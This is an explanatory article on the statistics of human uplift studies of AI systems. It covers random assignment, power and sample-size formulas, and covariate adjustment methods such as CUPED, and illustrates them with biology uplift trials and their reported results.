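# Using model predictions to make human uplift studies smaller: covariate adjustment, CUPED and prediction-powered inference

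## What an uplift study estimates and what sets its size

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI system, then compare the results. AI developers and governments use such studies to judge, for example, whether a new model would help a novice grow a virus or break into a computer network, which they cannot determine by testing the model alone. The studies are expensive because they need participants, sometimes for weeks, and often experts to grade their work. Many are therefore small, and a small study can easily miss an effect that matters.

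Some statistical methods use a prediction of each participant's result to estimate an effect more precisely from the same number of people. The prediction may come from a simple regression or a large language model. Whether these methods can make an uplift study smaller depends on why the study needs so many people.

### The two-arm trial

In the simplest uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to one of two groups, called arms. Participants in the AI arm may use the AI system, and those in the control arm may not. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed practitioners about 16 uplift studies, 15 of which were randomized trials with at least these two arms.

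Paskov and colleagues report that some researchers allow the control arm basic internet search, some allow other software, and some provide human experts. Uplift is measured relative to those resources, so an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what they were. An AI system may help participants a lot if their alternative is a search engine, but very little if it is a helpful virologist. Would-be attackers do not sign up for experiments, so researchers often recruit students or professionals in their place.

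Researchers then have to define success. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices in a laboratory access to either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Assessors who did not know which group a participant was in judged each task against a fixed pass mark. The team also registered one main outcome in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for these trials, includes this step among its 33 guidelines because researchers who measure many outcomes are tempted to report only the ones that came out well.

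The same guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it implies an improvement. That is a fair complaint, since the quantity is an average change and can be zero or negative.

The estimated uplift is also the effect of *access* to the AI system, so a participant who ignores the system still counts in the AI arm. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. Leaving out the participants who ignored the system would undo the randomization, because they chose not to use it and may differ from the rest in skill or motivation.

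### Why random assignment gives an unbiased answer

Every participant has two potential outcomes, one with the AI system and one without it. The effect on that participant is the difference between the two, which nobody can observe because each participant works in only one arm. A trial can still estimate the average effect across all participants using the difference in means, which is the average result in the AI arm minus the average result in the control arm. When the outcome is pass or fail, this is the difference between the two arms' success rates.

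In an invented trial with four people, Ana and Dev would fail with or without the AI system, Chloe would succeed either way, and Ben would succeed only with the system. The system helps one person in four, so the true uplift is 25 percentage points. If the researchers randomly assign two people to each arm, there are six equally likely assignments.

| AI arm | Control arm | Success with AI | Success in control | Difference in means |
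|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | Chloe, Dev | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ana, Chloe | Ben, Dev | 50% | 0% | +50 |
| Ana, Dev | Ben, Chloe | 0% | 50% | −50 |
| Ben, Chloe | Ana, Dev | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| Ben, Dev | Ana, Chloe | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Chloe, Dev | Ana, Ben | 50% | 0% | +50 |

None of the six estimates equals 25, but their average is exactly 25. Statisticians call an estimate unbiased when its average over all possible random assignments equals the true value, as it does here.

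Everyone has the same chance of being assigned to the AI arm, so that arm's average result, averaged over all possible assignments, equals the average that *all* participants would achieve with AI. The control arm's average likewise matches what all participants would achieve without it, so the difference between the two matches the average effect. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, show this by writing the estimate as the true effect plus an error term that averages to zero and is random only because the assignment is. The result goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. In his framework, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets it out, the potential outcomes are fixed numbers and only the assignment is random.

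The proof doesn't assume a model of human skill or require participants to be alike. It does require that one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else's result, and the comparison measures what it is meant to only if the control arm doesn't use AI. Both conditions can fail, and no method for handling predictions can correct for that. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about participants who share tips across arms and control participants who secretly use a chatbot, which is much easier than obtaining an unapproved drug in a medical trial.

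### How far off a single study can be

Researchers run the study only once, so they get one row of the table. In the worst row, the AI system appears to greatly reduce participants' success, only because Chloe, who would have succeeded anyway, was assigned to the control arm along with Ben. Randomization makes the arms comparable on average, but any single assignment may still put more of the stronger people in one arm.

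The variance of the difference in means measures this scatter. Athey and Imbens give it as:

variance = (variance of AI results ÷ people in AI arm) + (variance of control results ÷ people in control arm) − (variance of individual effects ÷ all participants)

The last term is a nuisance. It depends on how much the effect differs from person to person, and nobody sees both of a person's outcomes. Researchers usually drop it, which makes the calculated variance too large if anything. For the four-person trial the full formula gives a variance of 0.229, and its square root, 48 percentage points, is the standard error: the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Without the last term the figure would be 54 points. The same caution holds for pass-or-fail outcomes in general. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) contains a proof that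 the shorter formula is exactly right on average only when the effect is the same for everyone. (It is also right if one treats the participants as a random sample and wants the average effect in the large population behind them.)

A confidence interval uses the standard error to put a range around the estimate. If a reasonably large study were repeated many times, its estimates would follow a bell curve, so the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. With an estimate of 20 points and a standard error of 7, the interval is about 6 to 34. If many studies computed such intervals and all their assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that 95% is not the chance that one published interval contains the true effect.

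### Two errors and the power to avoid one of them

A Type I error, or false positive, is concluding that there is an effect when there is none. Researchers set the permitted rate of these errors, written alpha, before they see the data, usually at 5%. A Type II error is failing to detect a real effect. Power is the probability of detecting a true effect of a stated size. The convention is 80% power, which leaves a 20% chance of missing an effect of that size.

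A study's power depends on the effect size assumed. The same study might have 95% power to detect a very large uplift and 15% power to detect a modest one. Designers therefore often choose a power and report the smallest true effect that the study would detect with that power, called the smallest detectable effect.

A non-significant result from a small study is therefore weak evidence of safety. The data are compatible with no effect, but as Greenland and colleagues point out, they may be just as compatible with a large one. The confidence interval shows how much the study has ruled out, and an interval from −10 to +30 points rules out very little.

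### From error rates to a number of people

The sample size follows from these definitions in a few steps. To count as significant, an estimate must lie at least z_alpha standard errors from zero, where z_alpha is 1.96 for a two-sided alpha of 5%. ("Two-sided" means that the test looks for harm as well as benefit.) If the true effect sat exactly on that threshold, half of all estimates would fall short of it. For 80% power the true effect has to sit a further 0.84 standard errors beyond, and this second number is z_beta. So the study needs to be large enough that

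true effect = (z_alpha + z_beta) × standard error

With n people in each arm and a pass-or-fail outcome, the variance within an arm is p(1−p), where p is that arm's success rate. The squared standard error is then the sum of p(1−p) over the two arms, divided by n. Substituting that and solving for n gives the formula that Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, print for comparing two proportions:

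n per arm = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 20% of novices would complete a task with the internet alone, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40% with AI. The z-values add up to 2.80, which squared is 7.85. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the control arm and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the AI arm, for a total of 0.40. The squared difference between the two rates is 0.04. So n is 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04 = 78.5, and the study needs 79 people per arm, or 158 in all.

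If the effect is half as large, 20% against 30%, the variation falls slightly, to 0.37, but the squared difference drops to 0.01, so n rises to 291 per arm. That is 3.7 times as many people, and it would have been four times as many if the variation had not changed.

These sample sizes are approximate. A variant of the formula in the tutorial *Statistical primer* pools the two success rates when setting the significance threshold, and it gives 82 people per arm for the first case, compared with 79 from the simpler formula. Naqvi and colleagues found a similar gap in their own example, where an exact calculation showed that the formula's sample size gave 79.5% power instead of 80%. A difference of three people per arm is minor compared with the uncertainty about the true effect. Dropouts matter more, and planners have to recruit extra people to cover them.

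### Ways to need fewer people

The formula leaves only a few things to change. The table varies one at a time, starting from the 20%-against-40% study.

| Change to the design | People per arm |
|---|---|
| None (two-sided alpha 5%, power 80%) | 79 |
| Effect half as large (20% against 30%) | 291 |
| Power raised to 90% | 106 |
| Alpha tightened to 0.5% | 134 |
| One-sided test at 5% | 62 |
| A quarter of the variation removed | 59 |

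A larger effect reduces the required sample size most, because the formula squares the effect. But the effect depends on the AI system, the task and the people, so researchers can enlarge it only by studying something else, such as an easier task or a weaker control. Assuming a larger effect makes the planned study smaller but doesn't change the real effect. If the real uplift in the example is 10 points instead of 20, the study with 79 people per arm will detect it only about 31% of the time.

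Researchers can also make the study smaller by accepting more errors. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, needs 17 fewer people per arm here, but it doubles the rate of false claims of uplift when the AI system does nothing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets a stricter alpha of 0.5% for new causal claims about AI, which would add 55 people per arm. Whether a false claim of uplift is worse than a missed one depends on the decision the study will inform.

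Predictions can reduce only the variation term in the formula, by accounting for some of the differences between people that would otherwise count as noise. They don't make the AI system more helpful or justify a looser alpha. Suppose half the control participants have some laboratory experience and a 35% chance of success, while the other half have none and a 5% chance. The arm's overall rate is still 20% and its variance is still 0.16, but 0.0225 of that variance, about 14%, comes from the gap between the two halves. If the researchers measure experience before the study starts, they can correct for an unlucky draw that puts too many experienced people in one arm. The other 86% would remain even though the forecast in this example gives every participant's exact chance of success, because whether each person passes or fails still depends partly on luck.

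Some methods use predictions for extra people whom nobody tested or for finished work that no expert has graded, and these also help by reducing variance. All of the methods need to lower the unexplained variation without biasing the estimate or misstating its uncertainty. If a model overpredicts how well people in the AI arm perform and the analysis uses those predictions without correction, the estimated uplift will be too high, however many people take part. If the analysis overstates the precision gained from the predictions, the confidence intervals will be too narrow and the false positive rate will exceed the stated 5%.

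## How large current uplift studies are, and how their sizes were chosen

To use the sample-size formula, researchers have to guess two success rates before running the trial. For the largest laboratory uplift trial so far, the guesses were much too high. The researchers published their planning in detail, so readers can see how they chose the number of participants and what went wrong.

### A trial with 153 novices

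Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The 76 people in the control arm could search the internet but not use AI. The 77 in the AI arm could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had equipment and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them.

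The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team required all three because someone who fails at any one of them can't complete the whole process.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial using a simulation that assumed a success rate for each task in each arm. The table compares those rates with the results.

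| Task | Internet, planned | Internet, observed | AI, planned | AI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

If success at each task were independent of success at the others, the planned rate of success at all three in the internet arm would be 0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42 = 13%. The team instead assumed that people who succeeded at the cell culture would be more likely to succeed at the virus production, with a correlation of 0.40, which raised the figure to 18.8%.

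They chose a one-sided test at 5% with 90% power. The z-values are then 1.645 and 1.282, and their sum squared is 8.564. The formula from the previous section gives

n per arm = 8.564 × [0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596] ÷ 0.216² = 72.2

or 73 people. The variant that pools the two success rates gives 74.6, which matches the 75 per arm that the team reports. To allow for dropouts they aimed for 160 people and enrolled 153. A two-sided test would have needed 89 per arm by the simple formula, so testing in one direction only saved about 16 people per arm.

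Four people in the AI arm and 5 in the internet arm completed all three tasks. The risk ratio, which is the AI arm's success rate divided by the internet arm's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants can change a result like this a lot.

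The planners were about right on cell culture, but they expected most people to manage the DNA assembly, and fewer than one in five did. Hong and colleagues say that expert advice and pilot testing had made the work look easier than it was. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. The AI models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, so they were least useful on the task where the planners had hoped they would help most.

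### Was the trial too small?

The team had registered a z-test, but they switched to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, after seeing how few people had succeeded and before learning which arm anyone was in. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 for a significant result on that test.

Hong and colleagues then calculated the trial's power using the 6.6% success rate they had seen in the internet arm. It had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3, which correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% with AI. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) The simple formula gives slightly lower power, 34% and 67%, and Fisher's test is stricter still with counts this small, so the true power was probably a bit lower than the published figures.

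The team therefore describe their trial as underpowered. That is right for ratios but not for percentage points. The difference in means was −1.4 points, and an interval suited to small counts runs from about −10 to +7, which excludes the 21.6-point uplift the team had planned for. The trial provides fairly clear evidence that these models did not let an extra fifth of novices finish the work in eight weeks, but almost no evidence on whether AI doubles the number who finish. The ratio probably matters more for rare and catastrophic misuse, but it is hard to estimate when hardly anyone succeeds.

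Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI access multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% credible interval contains the effect with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not 22 separate pieces of evidence, because a person who gets stuck early in a task also misses every later step. The team chose the pooled model after seeing the results, so it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

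### Smaller studies in biology

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had the internet alone. The participants spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet-only group finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test confirmed the protein for three of the four in the AI group and two of the three in the internet-only group.

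With five people per arm, a one-sided Fisher's test reaches significance only if the arms differ by at least four successes. The pilot could therefore have detected only a very large effect, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have reduced the difference between the arms.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, got a much clearer result with hardly any more people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds worked through 206 difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between working with AI models and working without them. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate,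 is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

Part of the explanation is that the effect was large. The design also helped, since each person worked under both conditions, which largely cancels out differences in skill between people. A person's results without AI are a very good predictor of their results with it.

The design also has weaknesses. The ten people switched conditions in a fixed pattern instead of at random, and someone who learns a technique from the AI can still use it on the next question without AI. The interval is narrow because it is calculated from hundreds of answers, but these came from only ten people, so it is less reliable as an estimate for novices in general. The design would not work for most laboratory trials, because a participant who has spent eight weeks learning to grow cells is no longer a novice.

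Zhang and colleagues also recruited 47 people who could program, most of whom did one long coding task under one condition. About 15 people attempted each task. On one task the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without, a gap large enough to detect with 15 people. On another the scores were 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. The team suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed the advantage of having AI on that task, but 15 people are too few to distinguish that explanation from chance.

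Sample sizes have grown slowly since January 2024, when OpenAI published a test of whether GPT-4 helped people plan the creation of a biological threat. The trial had 50 PhD biologists and 50 students, and half of each group had access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Most later trials of written planning have been smaller.

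### What AI developers run before a release

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers in July 2025 and listed an uplift trial for only one of them, Anthropic. Each group in that trial had 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon.

Anthropic's later trials are of similar size. Anthropic reported one in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card describes a model's safety tests). Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for making a virus. Six had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. The trial had 28 people, though the total is sometimes given as 33 experts because it includes five runs of the AI system working without a person.

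Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group. With groups of six and twelve, a comparison has 80% power only if the true difference is about 1.4 standard deviations or more. A standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's result and the group's average. A difference of 1.4 standard deviations means that the average person with AI does better than about 92% of the people without it.

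Still, the trial was large enough for the decision Anthropic had attached to it. Anthropic had said in advance that it would treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. Even the best single protocol had two, so the trial didn't need more participants to show that the group had missed that threshold. Comparisons between models are much less reliable, and Anthropic warns that an earlier group, which averaged 5.6 failures with Opus 4.5, had four days for the task instead of three.

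A second trial in the same system card had no control group. Ten people used Mythos Preview to develop a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic looked for any plan that graders considered both much improved by the model and likely to work, and found none. In June 2026, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a version of this trial with five teams of three.

That June system card also describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant specialists or close to it, and the other three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if both kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by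 chance.

In September 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better. This reversal could be due to the model, the participants or chance, and five teams are too few to tell which. The human exercises in that system card had no group working without AI, so they cannot measure uplift. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* ("CB" stands for chemical and biological), encourages Anthropic to scale up its tests with people.

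### Sizes across other fields

Uplift studies in biology may not be typical of uplift studies in general. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, six were in biology and the rest covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and social science. The 16 studies ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000.

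These figures cover only studies by practitioners who agreed to be interviewed. Paskov and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND or at universities, contacted 53 practitioners. Sixteen took part, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Three of the studies will probably never be published. Sizes are reported only for the whole group, so the median can't be used to estimate the typical size of cybersecurity studies.

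Persuasion studies can be much larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, reports three experiments with almost 77,000 participants. People had a short online conversation with an AI model and then reported their opinions. The experiments didn't require a laboratory or expert graders, so each additional participant cost little. They needed many participants because they compared many models and persuasion methods, and because one conversation rarely changes an opinion much.

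If the median study in the RAND interviews split its 110 people evenly between two arms and 20% of the control arm succeeded, it would have 80% power to detect a rise to about 44%. It would probably miss any increase that didn't at least double the success rate. The table repeats this calculation for the studies above, using a two-sided 5% test and 80% power throughout. It gives effects in standard deviations so that pass-or-fail results and graded scores can be compared.

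| Study | People compared | Main outcome | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 5 and 5 | Completing a laboratory task | 1.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, one coding task | About 15 in all | Score on the task | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, virus protocol | 6 and 12 | Critical failures | 1.4 |
| OpenAI in 2024, biologists only | 25 and 25 | Graded accuracy | 0.8 |
| Median study in the RAND interviews | 55 and 55, if evenly split | Varies | 0.5 |
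| Hong and colleagues | 76 and 77 | Completing three tasks | 0.5 |

The real limits of the smallest studies are somewhat worse than the approximation suggests. Hong and colleagues are also the only biology team in the table to set out a full calculation of the kind in the previous section. Romero-Severson and colleagues reject such calculations on principle, Zhang and colleagues give no sample-size calculation in their methods, and Anthropic, in its account of the virus-protocol trial, doesn't explain why six people were enough for a control group.

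Money and time probably limit the size of these studies. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Others deliberately chose a narrower group of participants, because similar people produce less variation, though such a sample represents fewer people. The model may also change during a long study. A practitioner working on cybersecurity noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, and warned that a team recruiting over three months might unknowingly compare two different systems.

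The practitioners hardly mentioned statistical power. Their complaints were about what to measure, what to compare it with and how far the results apply, so Paskov and colleagues left statistical estimation out of their classification of problems.

### AI agents as pilot participants

One interviewee from an AI company suggested testing a study on AI agents before running it with people. Agents are cheap to run, and they might expose a badly worded task or a loophole that lets participants score well without doing the work. Paskov and colleagues add that agents should complement human participants, not replace them.

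Using agents to catch faulty tasks seems sensible, but the evidence is mixed on whether they can also estimate the success rates that the sample-size formula needs. In the virus-protocol trial, Anthropic's five runs without a person averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 for biologists who used the same model. But on a test of molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues found that the best AI model scored 0.49 by itself, while novices who could consult such models scored 0.25, so a pilot with agents would have forecast about twice the actual score for the AI arm.

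Agents can't help with the control arm, because its members work without AI. Tests with software agents also couldn't have shown that novices would fail to produce a virus in the lab. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies with people to detect such failures.

### Should uplift studies aim for power at all?

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because participants differ too much in aptitude and motivation and outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the AI. They also think that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

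They are right that watching people can reveal things no test would. In their early trials, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This led the team to suggest a possible safeguard, in which an AI system could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. A handful of volunteers was enough to discover this, and a power calculation would not have helped.

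The argument from human variety is weaker, because in a randomized trial variety among participants adds noise but not bias. Noise is a reason to recruit more people or to adjust for some of the differences between them. Decisions also sometimes depend on the results of uplift studies. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety designation.

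Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that the number of people in the AI arm should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, so that the study can catch a success that happens about 1% of the time. But if each of 100 people has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 63%. Raising it to 95% takes about 300 people. A single success also wouldn't show that the AI helped, since people can sometimes finish without it, as five did in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

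The Los Alamos team also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, and the formula partly supports this advice. Detecting a rise from 0% to 20% takes about 31 people per arm, compared with 79 for a rise from 20% to 40%, because an arm in which everyone fails has no variation. This approach depends on the AI arm doing much better. If the task is too hard for both arms, as the three core tasks were for Hong and colleagues' novices, the researchers learn very little about ratios.

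A formal test can also keep people from reading too much into the results. The AI arm did better on most steps in Hong and colleagues' trial, and with a purely descriptive analysis the team would probably have reported a clear benefit. Because they had fixed one main outcome in advance, they had to report that it showed no clear benefit. But "not significant" can mislead just as badly if the report leaves out an interval that extends to a 2.6-fold increase. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers should estimate the size of the effect instead of relying only on tests of its direction.

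Reporting an interval instead of a verdict seems the better aim, but a team that does this still needs a precise study to get a narrow interval. Romero-Severson and colleagues object more to significance testing than to large studies. They accept that a larger study is better if all else is equal, and for the future they propose one or a few large experiments, possibly run by a consortium, from which researchers could build cheaper tests.

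### Information that goes unused

Hong and colleagues collected data on participants' education, biology experience, AI experience and nonverbal reasoning, although they did not give the baseline surveys until the fifth session. The main analysis used none of these data and compared raw success rates. The team randomized people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions, but only to make sure there were enough workstations.

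Some of that information might have helped. In an exploratory analysis, people in the internet arm with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The successes also suggest that skill varied a lot. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so the 12% of the internet arm who produced a virus needed only DNA assembly as well to complete all three tasks. If success at virus production and DNA assembly were unrelated, about 2% of the arm would have completed all three, but 6.6% did. The AI arm shows the same tendency. This evidence comes from only nine people, but it suggests that the same few participants were good at all the tasks. A forecast that identified them beforehand would account for some of the variation that made the trial so imprecise.

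Some practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that researchers could take prior experience into account when randomizing, or adjust for participants' skill with AI afterwards.

None of the biology studies above reports using a language model's forecast of each participant's result as a covariate, or using prediction-powered inference, which combines many predictions with a smaller number of measured results. The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest. They had language models label participants' written comments, without giving the models information about who had used AI. They used the labels to describe how participants had worked, and scored the answers separately.

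## Adjusting for what is measured before randomization

Covariate adjustment is the standard way to use information like the reasoning scores that Hong and colleagues left out of their main analysis. A covariate is a fact about a participant that assignment to an arm cannot have affected, such as a test score from before the study. If people in the AI arm happen to have higher scores, the difference in mean outcomes probably overstates the uplift, and researchers can subtract an estimate of the excess.

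### Subtracting the luck of the draw

The adjusted estimate is

difference in means − theta × (average covariate in AI arm − average covariate in control arm)

Theta converts units of the covariate into units of the outcome. If each extra point on a pre-test is associated with a success rate 5 percentage points higher, theta is 5. If the AI arm averaged two points higher than the control arm on the pre-test, the adjustment subtracts 10 percentage points from the apparent uplift.

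The arms differ in the covariate only by chance, because access to AI cannot affect a score that people earned before they had access. The difference therefore averages zero over all possible assignments, and subtracting a fixed multiple of it leaves the average estimate at the true uplift. This holds for any theta that the researchers choose in advance, although a badly chosen theta adds noise.

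Suppose that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, from the invented four-person trial, took a ten-point pre-test and scored 6, 4, 8 and 2. The test is a decent guide but an imperfect one. Chloe, who succeeds with or without AI, has the top score, but Ana, who always fails, did better than Ben, who succeeds with AI. With theta set at 12.5 percentage points per test point, the six possible assignments give these estimates:

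| AI arm | Control arm | Difference in means | Pre-test difference | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | Chloe, Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana, Chloe | Ben, Dev | +50 | +4 | 0 |
| Ana, Dev | Ben, Chloe | −50 | −2 | −25 |
| Ben, Chloe | Ana, Dev | +100 | +2 | +75 |
| Ben, Dev | Ana, Chloe | 0 | −4 | +50 |
| Chloe, Dev | Ana, Ben | +50 | 0 | +50 |

Both sets of estimates average 25 points, the true uplift. Adjustment cuts the variance by 45%, from 0.229 to 0.125, and the standard error from 48 points to 35. It makes large errors rarer but does not improve every study. The whole gain here comes from the two worst assignments, which miss by 50 points instead of 75. The other four miss by 25 points either way, although in two of them the adjustment turns an overestimate into an underestimate or the reverse.

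The 12.5 comes from minimizing the variance. Write D for the difference in means and C for the difference in the covariate. The variance of D − theta × C is

variance of D − 2 × theta × covariance of D and C + theta² × variance of C

As theta changes, this traces a parabola, and its lowest point is at theta = covariance of D and C ÷ variance of C. Putting that value back in gives

adjusted variance = unadjusted variance × (1 − R²)

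where R is the correlation between D and C across the possible assignments. A real study has only one assignment, so researchers cannot calculate R directly. But if the covariate predicts results about equally well in both arms, R is close to the within-arm correlation, rho, which they can estimate from the participants. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, give the same factor, 1 − rho², for the average result in each arm.

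The required number of people is proportional to the variance, so it shrinks by the same factor.

| Within-arm correlation | Variance removed | People needed for every 100 without adjustment | Confidence interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 91 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 36 | 40% |

Because the formula squares the correlation, weak predictors are nearly worthless and strong ones are worth a lot.

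### CUPED

The strongest predictor of a measurement is often an earlier measurement of the same thing. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013) applied this idea to experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*. Their method, CUPED (controlled experiment using pre-experiment data), is the calculation above with each user's earlier behaviour as the covariate. It cut the variance by about 50%, so an experiment needed about half as many users or half as much time. The formula gives a reduction of that size when the correlation between the earlier and later measurements is about 0.7.

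Even at Microsoft, CUPED helps more on some parts of a product than on others. Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* reports the gain as 1 ÷ (1 − R²), the factor by which an unadjusted experiment would have to grow to match the adjusted one. On one part of a product, more than 68% of metrics had a factor of 1.05 or less, which means past behaviour explained under 5% of their variance. On another part, more than 55% of metrics had a factor above 1.2.

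Uplift studies are at a disadvantage here compared with a search engine, which has records of its users doing the same things the week before. A novice who has never grown a virus has no earlier result to adjust for, so the closest substitute is a pre-test of a related skill.

### Freedman's objection and Lin's reply

Researchers rarely know a good theta in advance, so they usually estimate it from the trial's own data by regressing each person's result on their arm and covariate. The coefficient on the arm is the adjusted estimate.

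Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, objected that randomization does not justify the assumptions behind such a regression. Using Neyman's framework, where only the assignment is random, he found that regression adjustment can reduce precision even in very large studies, that the usual regression standard errors can be wrong, and that the estimate has a small bias.

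The bias arises because the estimated theta depends on who landed in which arm. It can therefore be correlated with the covariate difference, and the product of the two need not average zero. The four-person trial is an extreme case, because four people are far too few for a regression. If the researchers estimate theta afresh from each assignment's data, the six adjusted estimates average 46 points instead of 25, and one of them is an impossible uplift of 200 points. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of participants, and the standard error to the square root of that number, so quadrupling the study's size cuts the bias to a quarter and the standard error to half.

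Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, accepted Freedman's mathematics but argued that in large enough samples the faults are minor or easy to fix. The loss of precision comes from using a single theta for both arms when the covariate matters more in one. In Lin's example, an extra point on the covariate corresponds to 10 more points of outcome in one arm and 2 in the other. Suppose the first arm is the AI arm, and its average on the covariate is one point below the average for the whole study.

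- With equal arms, the control arm averages one point above. The right correction adds 10 to the AI arm and takes 2 from the control arm, 12 in all. A pooled theta of 6 adds 6 and takes 6, which also makes 12.
- If the AI arm is nine times larger, the control arm averages nine points above. The right correction is 10 + 18 = 28. The pooled theta is now 9.2, and the correction comes to 92.

In a two-arm trial with equal arms, the errors cancel, and in large samples ordinary adjustment is at least as precise as no adjustment. For other designs, Lin recommends fitting a separate line in each arm. Researchers use one line to predict the average result if everyone in the study had AI and the other to predict it if nobody had, then take the difference. This is equivalent to adding treatment-by-covariate interactions to a single regression, which lets the covariate's slope differ between arms. In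 large samples, this version is never less precise than the difference in means, even when the true relationship is far from linear. "Robust" standard errors, which don't rely on the regression model being correct, fix the second fault.

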